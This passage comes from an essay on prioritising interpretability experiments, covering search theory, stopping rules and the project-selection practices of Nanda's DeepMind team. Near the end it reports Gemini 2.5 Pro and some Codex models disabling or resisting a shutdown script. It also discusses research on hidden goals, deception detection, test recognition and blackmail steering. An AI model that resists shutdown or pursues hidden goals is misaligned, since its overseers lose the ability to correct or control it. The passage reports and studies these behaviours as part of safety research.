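A related approach, which Miranda (2026) credits to Michael Bernstein and calls "vectoring", is to start with the assumption that would make the project fail if it were false, and test it with the experiment that takes the least effort to give an answer. Everything else gets the simplest version that works. Steinhardt's calculation treats every part as essential, so it helps to include only the parts whose failure would make the whole project fail, which probably excludes a dashboard for displaying a probe's results.

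### Ceilings, baselines and brute force

A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform. Steinhardt measures it by replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats, for example by using information that won't be available when the system is in use. If the system does badly even then, there is no point in building the real component.

The dictionary built from labels was also a ceiling, an ideal result the researchers could compare with the autoencoders' results. A team that hopes to edit a model's behaviour with autoencoder entries could likewise try the edits with labelled directions first. But if the team mainly doubts whether an autoencoder can find those directions, cheating on that component leaves the doubt untested. In such cases, Steinhardt suggests cheating on everything else.

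Researchers can also use a ceiling to test a measurement. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 autoencoders of five designs on artificial data with 16,384 known directions. As the ceiling, it added an "oracle" that used 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values. It also added three damaged autoencoders that had random weights or shuffled directions. A benchmark that can't rank the oracle above the damaged versions is a poor guide to which design is better. The data came from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark meant to help researchers diagnose why an autoencoder scores badly.

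A baseline gives the score that a method should beat. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random versions, which served as baselines. The trained ones scored 0.90 for interpretability and the baselines 0.87. On a test of whether a few entries could detect a concept, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69, and on causal editing the baselines were slightly ahead, at 0.73 to 0.72. Without the baselines, a team might have taken the 0.90 as evidence that training had worked very well.

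A brute-force method is slow but simple, and it gives reliable results for checking a faster method. The standard example in interpretability is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, one component at a time. Attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all these patches at once from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to very small changes. But patching makes a large change, and the output may not change in proportion, so the estimates can be far off.

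A team can benefit from the slow method without running it on everything. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) give an example from the small model GPT-2 in which four components accounted for 80% of the error. Many errors on a single prompt also had the same sign, so the researchers measured a small sample exactly and added the median error to the estimates they hadn't checked. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

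Teams have to repeat the check for each new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the fast and exact methods on models that control robots. On GR00T N1.7, the fast estimates correlated at 0.946 with the exact effects. On π0.5, the fast method predicted that changing the directions in an instruction would have the largest positive effect of any change tested, but the exact effect was negative.

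### A failed attempt and a failed approach

One failed experiment seldom rules out an approach. Steinhardt explains that it usually tests just one version of the idea. If an approach has three steps and there are ten ways to do each, it has 1,000 versions, and one failure rules out 0.1% of them. If researchers could test each step separately, they would need only 30 tests, but often nothing works until several steps are right at once.

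Researchers could easily have made this mistake with attribution patching. *AtP* (2024) identified two kinds of failure that made the method miss important components. In one, the model's attention was so concentrated on certain words that the gradients poorly predicted the effect of a large change. In the other, positive and negative effects cancelled out. The researchers addressed both with small changes to the calculation, but even without those changes, the method outperformed every alternative they tested.

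Steering with sparse autoencoders is a similar case. Researchers often choose dictionary entries by how closely their activity correlates with the desired behaviour, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking the highest-scoring entries was not the best choice. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) got better results by discarding entries that had little of the expected effect on the model's output. A team that got poor steering with the usual selection method would have learned more about that method than about autoencoders. But these improvements don't show that autoencoders steer better than simpler methods.

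A failure should still lower a team's confidence somewhat. Suppose an approach has a 30% chance of being sound, and each version of a sound approach has a 20% chance of working. One failure lowers the chance that the approach is sound from 30% to about 26%, and ten independent failures lower it to about 4%. But if all ten versions share a faulty dataset, their failures should count as closer to one failure than to ten.

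The problem may also be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are valid or how quickly a valid one would produce results. In one example, an approach starts with a 50% chance of being valid, and a period of fruitless work lowers this to 20.1%. An equal period of fruitless work on a second approach then raises the first one's chance to 20.8%, because it suggests that the problem is hard and that the first approach may have needed more time. The change is small, but failures elsewhere can be a reason to reconsider an approach that a team has set aside.

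A team that took Steinhardt's warning too far could excuse any number of failures. He avoids this by trying hard to prove his own ideas wrong and by asking why each attempt failed. He once spent months on several approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after a couple of weeks. He thinks a feeling that an idea won't work is a good reason to look for an argument that rules it out, but doesn't rule it out by itself. In mathematics, a counterexample to an intermediate claim rules out every proof that relies on it. A ceiling can do something similar for experiments. If the version that cheats fails, and the researchers have built it correctly, the versions that don't cheat are unlikely to work.

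Looking for the cause of a failure is another ordering problem. Ünlüyurt describes the rule for a system in which exactly one component is at fault: divide the probability that each component is the cause by the time or money needed to check it, and start with the highest result. Suppose a probe has failed, and the team suspects a bug in the code (10% likely, 10 minutes to check), the wrong layer (20%, 30 minutes), bad labels (40%, 2 hours) or a model that doesn't represent the property at all (30%, several weeks). The team should check them in that order, even though bad labels are the most likely cause. If it rules out the first three, it can conclude that the model doesn't represent the property without spending weeks checking, provided that its list of causes was complete.

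## Theory: choosing among rival lines and knowing when to stop

A team choosing among rival lines of research often needs only one of them to work, whereas every essential part of a project has to succeed. A team that wants to detect lies could train probes, train sparse autoencoders, or have a second model read the first model's chain of thought, and then use whichever worked best. It has to decide which line to try first, when a result is good enough to stop looking, and how long to keep working on a line that has produced nothing.

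### A reserve value for each line

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman gave an exact rule for the first two decisions. In his model, a searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening a box costs *c* and reveals a reward *X*. She knows the odds for each box beforehand and can stop at any time, but she keeps only the best reward she has found.

Suppose the best result so far is worth *y*. Another line improves on it by *X* − *y* if *X* is larger and by nothing otherwise, so the expected gain from trying the line is E[max(*X* − *y*, 0)] − *c*. This gain shrinks as *y* rises. The line's reserve value *z* is the point at which it reaches zero:

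*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Each line of research has a threshold value, *z*, and a team that already has a result worth more than *z* has no reason to try that line. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to try the line with the highest *z* first and to stop once the best result so far is worth more than the *z* of every untried line.

If a line produces something worth *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, the equation becomes *c* = *p*(*R* − *z*), so *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*, as long as *pR* is greater than *c*. Here are two such lines:

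| | Risky line | Safe line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 20% | 80% |
| Value of a success | 100 | 60 |
| Cost | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value minus cost | 15 | 43 |
| Reserve value | 75 | 53.75 |

The risky line should go first, although its expected value is much lower. If it succeeds, the team stops, because 100 is more than 53.75. If it fails, the team tries the safe line. On average, this order yields −5 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−5 + 0.8 × 60) = 49.4.

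Starting with the safe line yields 48.4. Even if that line succeeds, its 60 is below the risky line's reserve value of 75, so the team always tries both lines. The team ends up with the same result in either order, but starting with the risky line gives it a 20% chance of skipping the safe line and saving 5. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar example by noting that the searcher opens the second box whatever she finds in the safe one, so opening the safe one first doesn't help her decide what to do next.

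Weitzman's example was a research department deciding which of two technologies for making the same product to develop first. One was cheaper and quicker to develop, with a higher average saving and less risk, and was worth 55.5 by itself. The other had a 20% chance of a very large saving and was worth 19.7 by itself. Yet starting with the riskier technology was worth slightly more, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with the safer one.

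A line's reserve value, *z*, doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes below *z* are, so a team only has to estimate how likely the line is to do better than *z*, and by how much.

Choosing the line with the largest expected gain over the current best result can be a mistake. Scully and Terenin (2025) give an example in *The Gittins Index*. A searcher has a reward of 10 in hand and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. One has a 1/2 chance of containing 14, and the other has a 1/5 chance of containing 18. The first box has the larger expected gain, 1 against 0.6, but the second has the higher reserve value, 13 against 12. Opening the second box first gives a better expected result, 11.4 against 11.3. The difference is small here, but in other cases choosing by expected gain can do arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

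#### When any success will do

The rule becomes simpler if every line would produce the same result, such as a lie detector that meets a fixed standard. All the *R*s are then equal, and sorting by *R* − *c*/*p* gives the same order as sorting by *p*/*c*, the chance of success per unit of cost. A swap argument like the one for the parts of a project confirms this. Trying line 1 before line 2 is cheaper on average when

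*c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂ < *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁, which rearranges to *p*₁/*c*₁ > *p*₂/*c*₂

The team therefore sorts essential parts by their chance of failure per unit of time, and rival lines by their chance of success per unit of time. This also favors trying baselines early. Suppose a simple probe takes 1 week and has a 30% chance of meeting the standard, while an autoencoder method takes 8 weeks and has a 40% chance. Starting with the probe takes 6.6 weeks on average, and starting with the autoencoder takes 8.6.

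### What can change the order

In the first example, the risky line should go first only if its chance of success is above about 10.8%. At 10%, its reserve value falls to 50 and the safe line should go first. Few interpretability teams could tell 10% from 20% using their own track record, but the mistake would make little difference. If the true chance is 10%, starting with the risky line would yield 43.7 instead of 44.

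The risky line also loses its place if a success is worth less than 78.75 instead of 100. Long shots often have the noisiest estimates, so the optimizer's curse tends to push them too far up the list. A team should shrink its estimates before it calculates reserve values.

A deadline can also reverse the order, because the argument for starting with a long shot depends on having time to try something else afterwards. If the team has time for only one line, it should choose the safe one, which is worth 43, compared with 15 for the long shot. Weitzman notes that his rule doesn't determine the order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes.

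The rule also assumes that the team can use only one result. Two lines that answer different questions aren't rivals, and a team with enough time should pursue both if each is worth the effort. Finally, a searcher may be able to take a box without opening it, as when a team adopts a published method without testing it first. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping rule can then differ from Weitzman's.

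### Rival lines with pilots

Weitzman's model also leaves out research that a team can abandon partway. Scully and Terenin describe a version of the model in which a searcher spends a little to read a box's label, then decides whether to spend the rest to open it.

The label is much like a pilot. Take the earlier line with a 20% chance of success, a value of 100 and a cost of 30. Without a pilot, its reserve value is −10, so any other option that breaks even is better. Now add the pilot, which costs 3 and passes 80% of live lines and 10% of dead ones. If the team already has a result worth *y*, running the pilot and funding the line only after a pass gains

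0.16 × (100 − *y*) − 0.24 × 30 − 3

on average, because the line is live and passes 16% of the time, and the team spends the 30 in the 24% of cases where the line passes. This is zero when *y* is 36.25, which is the line's new reserve value. A pass raises it to 55, and a fail lowers it below zero.

If a rival line has a reserve value of 30, the team should run the pilot first, then continue with the line if the pilot succeeds and switch to the rival if it fails. If the rival's reserve value is 45, the team should start with the rival. The option of running a pilot makes the line a serious candidate even though it isn't worth funding outright, but a rival may still rank higher.

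### Explore or exploit

Lines of research also differ from boxes in that they can produce useful results along the way. A team with a method that works fairly well can keep applying it (exploiting) or spend the time on a method that might be better (exploring). Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. One of Weber's examples in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* is a researcher dividing time between favourite open problems.

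In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that the best strategy is again to calculate one number for each option and choose the highest. The number is now known as the Gittins index:

*G* = max E[*r*₀ + *βr*₁ + *β*²*r*₂ + …] / E[1 + *β* + *β*² + …]

Here *r*ₜ is the reward in period *t*, and *β* is a discount factor below 1, so later rewards count for less. Both sums run until the player stops, and the maximum is over all stopping rules. The index is therefore the best average reward per period that a player who is free to quit can get from an option. It is also the fixed payment per period that would make the player indifferent between the option and the payment. Weitzman's reserve value is the Gittins index of a closed box.

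The freedom to quit favours options that people know little about. Weber gives a table of the index for drugs with unknown success rates, using a discount factor of 0.9. A drug that has worked for 1 patient out of 3 has an index of 0.5163, and one that has worked for 5 out of 11 has an index of 0.5156. (His slides give 2 out of 5 and 6 out of 13, but those counts include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each drug.) The next patient should get the less-tested drug, despite its lower estimated success rate, because it is more likely to turn out to be very good and the doctor can soon drop it if it isn't.

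A new line of research deserves some extra credit for the same reason. The credit shrinks as the future matters less, so a team with six months of funding should explore less than one with five years.

### Related lines and the cost of switching

Gittins's proof requires that working on one option reveals nothing about the others, that options don't change while nobody works on them, and that switching between them carries no penalty. Research often breaks all three conditions.

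Rival lines of research often rest on a shared assumption, so when one fails, the others become less likely to work. Suppose two methods for detecting deception can work only if models represent deception in a simple form, and there is a 50% chance that they do. If they do, each method has a 60% chance of working, so each starts with a 30% chance overall. When the first method fails, the chance that the assumption holds falls to 29%, and the second method's chance of working falls to 17%. If a success is worth 60 units of effort and the second method takes 15, its expected value minus effort drops from +3 to −4.7. A team that treated the methods as independent would still pursue the second one, because its estimate would stay at +3.

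Trying one line early can also help a team judge related lines. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents are closely related to those of other boxes, but except in elementary cases he saw no simple rule for how much to favour it.

When a problem's difficulty is unknown, failure on one line can change how promising another looks, even if the two share no assumptions. Wu shows that a researcher who knows how hard a problem is should give each approach the same fixed amount of work, then drop it for good. If she doesn't know, she should sometimes return to approaches she has dropped, since failures elsewhere can make them look more promising. In one of his examples, she works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides her effort between the two until 2.25 before looking for a third.

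Switching lines slows a team down because people have to learn new tools and they forget the details of their earlier work. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, prove that with switching costs, no index calculated from each option alone can always give the best choice. The cost of returning to a line matters only if the team might return, which depends on how uncertain the rival lines are. The same line would therefore need a different index value against a safe rival than against a risky one.

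The problem comes from losses that recur at every switch, not from the one-off effort of starting a line, which Weitzman's rule already includes. In the simple case where each line's rewards are steady and certain, Banks and Sundaram correct for this exactly by lowering the index of any line not in use by the loss per switch times (1 − *β*). If each switch loses four weeks of output and *β* is 0.98 per week, a rival has to be more than 8% better to justify a move.

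Research lines that a team isn't working on also change as new models appear and other labs publish results, so a list of priorities goes out of date even if the team has learned nothing from its own work.

The index can be useful even when it isn't exactly right. Scully and Terenin describe good results from using it in Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a system's best settings in few trials, although the options there are closely related. Weitzman hoped that something like his rule would remain part of any good strategy, but conceded that this might be wishful thinking. Neither source offers evidence from research teams, whose probability estimates are much less reliable.

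### Many candidates: successive halving

Calculating reserve values requires an estimate of every line's chances, which may be impractical for a long list of small ideas. Successive halving doesn't require these estimates. The researcher gives every candidate the same short test, drops the worse half, doubles the length of the test for the rest, and repeats until one is left. Karnin, Koren and Somekh introduced the method in 2013. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training a model.

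With 16 ideas and a first test of one day, it works like this:

| Round | Ideas | Days per idea | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

This takes 64 days, half the 128 days needed to test all 16 ideas for 8 days each. If every round builds on the earlier work, the last two ideas get 15 days each in total. Giving all 16 ideas that much time would take 240 days.

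In one of Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving chose among 100 settings for a classifier and reached the same low error more than ten times faster than dividing the time equally among them. In another, with 64 settings for a model that predicts film ratings, it reached a given error two to eight times as fast as equal division.

The method also requires few evaluations, only 30 in the example above. In another experiment, two methods that checked their results at every step needed the fewest training steps, but successive halving finished sooner because the checks took so long. Research teams have a similar problem if senior people have to stop their own work to review each idea.

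#### When early results mislead

Successive halving works if early results rank the ideas in roughly the same order as late ones. Jamieson and Talwalkar show that an early comparison of two candidates is certain to be right once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final scores. If one idea would end at 80 and another at 70, each early score must be less than 5 points from its final value. In practice, researchers don't know how quickly a score will settle, so they can never completely rule out a candidate that is doing badly.

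Judging ideas by their early results most disadvantages those that take longest to produce any. A probe can produce a score on the first afternoon, while an autoencoder may need days of training and adjustment before it produces anything useful. After one day, the probe will look better even if the autoencoder would give better results after a month. A team can reduce this problem by comparing ideas that take about the same time to show results and ranking slower ideas separately.

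Errors also accumulate over the rounds. Going from 16 ideas to 1 takes four cuts. If the best idea has a 90% chance of surviving each cut, it has a 66% chance of winning, which falls to 41% if its chance of surviving each cut is 80%.

Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving can't do much worse than dividing the time equally, but the guarantee is fairly weak for a short list of ideas. If a team has 64 days and 16 ideas, equal division gives each idea 4 days, and the chosen idea can fall short of the best by at most twice the largest error in a 4-day score. Successive halving gives each idea 1 day in the first round, and the limit is eight times the largest error in a 1-day score.

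The theoretical saving also depends on the number of ideas. If the final scores are evenly spaced and settle at the same rate, the time needed to guarantee finding the best of *n* ideas grows roughly with 4*n* log₂ *n* for successive halving and with *n*² for equal division. These figures are equal for 16 ideas, but for 100 ideas they are about 2,700 and 10,000.

Users of the method still have to choose how many ideas to include. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) explains that short tests of many ideas may eliminate good ones, while long tests of a few may waste time on poor ones. *Hyperband* (2016) addresses this by running successive halving several times with different numbers of ideas, each with about the same total budget. A team with 128 days could spend 64 on the tournament above and 64 on testing 8 slower ideas for 8 days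 each, with no early cuts.

### How long to wait for a signal

Successive halving compares ideas that all produce scores. But often a team has a single line of research that has produced no results yet, and it has to decide whether the lack of results means the line won't work.

Suppose the line starts with a probability *p*₀ of being live. If it is live, each week of work has a chance *s* of producing a clear signal, and if it is dead, no signal ever comes. After *n* silent weeks, the probability that the line is live is

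*pₙ* = *p*₀(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*p*₀(1 − *s*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*₀]

For a line that starts at 50%, this gives:

| Weekly chance of a signal if the line is live | After 2 silent weeks | After 5 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Either 10% or 50%, equally likely | 35% | 24% | 15% |

Some interpretability teams use a two-week time-box, which is a good test of a line of research only if a sound idea would probably produce a signal within two weeks. Finding nothing in that time is strong evidence against a line that should have shown something quickly, but very weak evidence against a slow one. Before it starts, a team can estimate the chance of a signal by asking how surprised it would be to see nothing by the deadline if the idea were sound.

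The last row is for a team that doesn't know how quickly results should come. After ten weeks without a signal, the probability that the line is live is 15%. Using the average rate of 30% would wrongly put it at 3%. A live line that has gone that long without a signal is probably a slow one, so each further week without a signal is weaker evidence against it.

False signals weaken the evidence too. If a live line has a 10% weekly chance of producing a signal and a dead line has a 5% weekly chance of producing something that looks like one, ten weeks without a signal lower the probability that the line is live from 50% to just 37%. An apparent signal would only double the odds. This is a realistic worry in interpretability, where even networks with random weights can produce plausible explanations.

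#### When to stop

The probability alone doesn't determine when to stop. If a signal would be worth *V* and a week of work costs *k*, another week is worthwhile when *pₙsV* is greater than *k*. The probability only falls during a silence, so once a week isn't worth its cost, later weeks won't be either. The team should stop when

*pₙ* < *k*/(*sV*)

Suppose a signal would be worth 40 weeks of work. If the slow line is live, it has a 10% chance of producing a signal each week. The team should stop when the chance that the line is live falls below 25%, which happens after 11 silent weeks. For the fast line, with a 50% weekly chance, the threshold is 5%, and the team should stop after 5 silent weeks. The team gives up on the fast line sooner, but by then the line is almost certainly dead. It drops the slow line when that line still has a 24% chance of being live, because finding out would take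 too long. Wu likewise finds that a researcher who knows how hard a problem is should spend less time on each approach when sound approaches produce results quickly, and more when new ideas are hard to find.

A team should stop earlier when it has a good alternative. If it could start a new line with a 30% chance of being live, the same weekly chance of a signal and the same value, it should leave the slow line after 9 weeks without a signal instead of 11.

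Some lines can't produce a signal at first because the team has to build a dataset or train a model, so the lack of a signal during that period isn't evidence. Scully and Terenin give an index that accounts for such delays when the aim is to finish one of several jobs as soon as possible. For each possible deadline, the team divides the time it expects to spend by the chance of success before the deadline, then takes the lowest ratio. Suppose a line needs 3 weeks of preparation and has a 50% chance of being live, and a live line has a 50% chance of producing a signal each week after that. The ratio is lowest for a 6-week deadline, at 12.3 weeks of work per success. A team that judged the line one week at a time would never start it, because the line has no chance of success in the first week.

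A team may also have to decide whether to give up on the goal. In Wu's model, if a hard problem is only slow to solve, the researcher should never stop looking for new approaches, however many have failed. If it may be impossible, she should try no more than a certain number of approaches. Real teams also have other goals, which is a reason to stop sooner.

### Past spending

None of these calculations includes the time or money a team has already spent on a line, which economists call a sunk cost. The team can't get it back by continuing or by stopping, so it doesn't affect which option is better.

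Suppose a team has spent 20 weeks on a line of research and needs 4 more for a 30% chance of a result worth 20 weeks of work. The expected net value of continuing is 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 weeks, so the team should continue, even though the whole project will have taken 24 weeks for an expected return of 6. If it needed 10 more weeks instead of 4, the expected net value would be −4 weeks, and the team should stop.

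Past work can still affect the decision by reducing the work that remains. In the example with 3 weeks of preparation, the ratio falls from 12.3 weeks per success to 4 once the preparation is done. A rival at 10 weeks per success would have been the better choice at the start but is now worse. The team should stay with the line because less work remains, and the same reason would apply if another laboratory had done the preparation. A promise to a collaborator can also count, since breaking it would do harm in the future.

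Ten weeks without a signal make it less likely that a line of research will produce results, so a team that continues because it has already put in ten weeks is treating evidence against the line as a reason to pursue it.

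## How interpretability teams describe their own choices

Interpretability teams rarely have good estimates of the probabilities that these calculations require, and their published accounts of how they choose experiments include almost no calculations. They follow rules of thumb instead, such as trying the quickest experiment first or giving an idea two weeks. Some of these rules lead to nearly the same choices as the calculations would, while others suit only teams with particular advantages. The most detailed accounts come from Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind.

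### Nanda's four stages

Nanda had supervised more than 20 papers when he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides a project into four stages.

| Stage | Goal | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideation | Choose a problem | Extend an existing paper, or take a problem from a mentor |
| Exploration | Gain information | Find out what changes in a model when developers train it to chat |
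| Understanding | Find evidence for and against specific hypotheses | Test whether a chat model stores a summary of the user's prompt in the marker that ends the user's turn |
| Distillation | Turn the findings into a few well-supported claims | Write a draft, notice which experiments are missing, and run them |

Whether an experiment is worth running can depend on the stage of the research. A researcher who is exploring has no hypothesis to test yet, so she needs experiments likely to turn up something unexpected. Once she has hypotheses, she needs experiments whose results would differ depending on which is true. Nanda looks for these by imagining that a hypothesis is true, working out what else would follow, and picking a consequence he can check.

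He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they misjudge which stage they are in. While they are still exploring, they expect a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad when they have neither. He recommends running many quick experiments and plotting the data in many different ways, without worrying about which experiment is best.

During exploration, Nanda ranks experiments by how much information they provide per unit of time, much as Steinhardt does with the parts of a project. In practice this often means ranking them by time alone, because someone who knows little about a problem can usually estimate how long an experiment will take but can't predict which one she will learn the most from. Nanda also advises researchers to put most of their probability on explanations they haven't thought of yet, and nobody can calculate how much information an experiment should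 provide about those.

While exploring, he asks whether he is learning enough per unit of time. Once he starts testing hypotheses, he asks what he is learning and whether it is relevant, which is closer to asking whether a result could change a decision. By the time he writes up a project, he may know enough to justify a slow experiment that will settle the question.

Nanda also saves time by making experiments smaller. He tests code on a small model before running it on the target model, and he trains on a little data first to look for any sign of the expected effect. Before going far with an idea, he asks what would show him most quickly that it was doomed. He prefers several rough tests that attack the idea from different angles to one elaborate test. Small models are safe to use for finding bugs but less reliable for rejecting an idea, because they may lack the property being studied.

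#### Goals, reviews and predictions

Nanda writes down goals at three levels. The goal of the whole project usually takes months, the sub-goal for its current part takes weeks, and the immediate objective takes days. He recommends stopping at least once a day to check that the current work is still the top priority, and doing a longer review each week of progress, what took the most time and what got in the way. Between reviews, he advises carrying out the plan without worrying whether it is the best one. He also warns that people who switch direction all the time never explore anything well enough to learn from it.

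A fixed schedule for reviewing whether to continue helps because a failing line of research gives no clear signal to stop. Each week without a result lowers the chance of success only slightly, so no single week seems decisive.

Nanda thinks people can train their research taste deliberately. He recommends writing down a prediction before pursuing an idea, then asking whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgment. He also suggests that before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, researchers predict the mentor's answer and reasons, then look into any differences. They can also guess a paper's results before reading it.

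A student who meets with a mentor weekly could check dozens of predictions about the mentor's answers a year, far more than the handful of lessons Olah thinks researchers get from their own finished ideas. But predicting a mentor's answers teaches the student to agree with the mentor, who may be wrong. Predictions about experiments take longer to check but don't depend on the mentor being right. Nanda warns that researchers usually become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are accurate.

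### How Google DeepMind's team picks a problem

Nanda's four stages help a researcher who already has a project. In December 2025 his team published its procedure for deciding which projects to start. The team aims for a good outcome when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

Nanda described the choice as a series of filters in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the team published the procedure. The team starts with everything it could do to help. It then keeps the problems on the critical path, meaning those somebody has to solve for AGI to go well. Of these, it keeps the ones where interpretability researchers have a comparative advantage, and finally the ones they can study on today's models.

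Comparative advantage is a broader criterion than whether a problem counts as interpretability. The team believes its members are good at working with activations, even when the goal isn't to understand anything, and at investigating why a model did something odd. Many safety problems don't meet this criterion because a different team could fix them with better training data. Models' ability to recognise when they are being tested did meet it, because realistic tests are hard to write, partly since models can detect text written by another language model, and steering doesn't depend on realistic text.

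Filters are quick to apply, but they don't allow trade-offs. Suppose a team scores problems out of 10 for importance, advantage and ease of study, and requires at least 5 on each. A problem that scores 10, 10 and 4 fails even though the product of its scores is 400, compared with 125 for a problem that passes with three 5s. Near misses therefore deserve another look. The team thinks about strategy every so often, identifies promising areas, and then looks for projects within them, rather than going through the whole sequence for every project.

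#### North Stars and proxy tasks

Once the team has chosen a problem, it needs to define success. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes the team's real goal, called the North Star, from a proxy task that it can measure on today's models. If the North Star is to stop future models from acting differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. The team checks a proxy task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star.

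The DeepMind team shows that choosing a proxy can be difficult, using the hypothetical goal of catching an AI that secretly works against its developers. One possible North Star is to identify hidden goals. As a proxy, researchers could train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment, but their investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a sophisticated text search could solve part of the problem. The DeepMind team admires the experiment but is very unsure whether such solutions would work on a real case.

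Another possible North Star is detecting deception, with the proxy task of catching models that lie in natural situations, such as when a user asks whether the model faked a test result. Researchers would first have to find such cases and show that they involve deception. The team thinks it reasonable to put off this work until better examples exist. It also recommends waiting to study deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, because nobody knows what future versions of those models will look like. Waiting is easy to overlook when ranking projects, but it makes sense if today's results probably won't carry over and a better proxy will appear without the team's effort.

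A proxy task can also become less reliable as a measure once people optimise for it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. The team imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. The detector could get an excellent score on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss any model that lied without writing one. The team advises researchers to challenge their own proxy regularly, by testing on different data and asking how it could diverge from the North Star, and to replace it if it does.

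A proxy task is in effect a pilot experiment, and a gamed proxy produces false positives. A team that tries many methods on one proxy and keeps the best gets more false positives because of the optimizer's curse.

If a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can be a prediction, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. The team wants these predictions to be about what the model does. For example, it is more impressed when a vector built from prompts about tests increases the model's rate of blackmail than when a dictionary entry has some causal effect and looks related to test recognition.

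### Simple methods first, and a two-week limit

Once the team has chosen a task, it tries every method that might apply, starting with the easiest. It lists prompting, steering, probes, reading the chain of thought, and prefill attacks, in which researchers write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. It recommends spending a few days on these before considering anything more elaborate. The theory of rival lines supports this order, because a quick method can have a better chance of success per day of work even if it is less likely to succeed overall.

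How easy a method is depends on what a group already has. If it has trained the networks needed to trace a model's computations, using them may take only minutes. The team also points out that every extra component adds settings to adjust and places for bugs, and that nobody will use a method that is too complicated. It admits that it shares the field's bias towards fancy techniques. It still wants new methods, but only after the standard ones have failed on a task that matters, and it would first find out why they failed.

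#### Exploring without a task

Some projects begin with curiosity instead of a task. For these, the team recommends starting in what it calls a robustly useful setting, where discoveries could matter for several reasons. Examples include real cases of deception in deployed models and models that reason at length. The team doesn't count toy models, very small language models or models deliberately trained to have a flaw, because researchers could spend their time on quirks that don't appear anywhere else. It will still consider projects that use these models but asks for a more convincing North Star and proxy task.

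The researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. Every few days they stop to ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. At the end, ideally with help from someone outside the project, they look for a proxy task that their findings make possible. If they can't find one, they try another approach or another problem. If they still want to continue, they extend the period only once, with a set limit.

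A limit this short suits only ideas that show results quickly. With a two-week limit and one two-week extension, researchers would wrongly drop 66% of sound research directions that have a 10% chance of producing a signal each week, but only 6% of those with a 50% chance. The team accepts that the right period depends on how long experiments take and how many people are involved, and that research on new model architectures needs longer. It also lets readers treat the deadline as a check-in, after which they can continue if they have new ideas or see progress, because its aim is to keep them from continuing without ever deciding to.

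Nanda's team often recommends mixing the two styles, particularly to newer researchers. Researchers choose a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days and then reconsider it. The team did this with transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro. The task was at one point to find strange behaviour and at another to look for signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. The researchers found some of both, including a transcript in which the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading". They report that the work was much less productive before they had a North Star.

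### What happened in particular projects

The team's main example of simple methods being enough is the investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The broader aim was to learn how to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned has a harmless explanation. The model sometimes resisted even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which made a worrying explanation more tempting. But its chain of thought pointed to conflicting instructions, and a clearer prompt stopped the behaviour, as that explanation predicted.

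The explanation may not cover every model. Palisade, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Nanda's team couldn't examine those models' internals, but speculated that models trained for coding might treat the script as a puzzle. Stopping early was reasonable for a question about Gemini, but it left the more general question open.

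#### A fixed task and a changing method

Training data sometimes contains a spurious cue, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer, and developers can't always remove it. For example, a capable model might notice hints that it is in training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang set out to stop a model from learning a spurious cue when every training example contained it, without changing the data.

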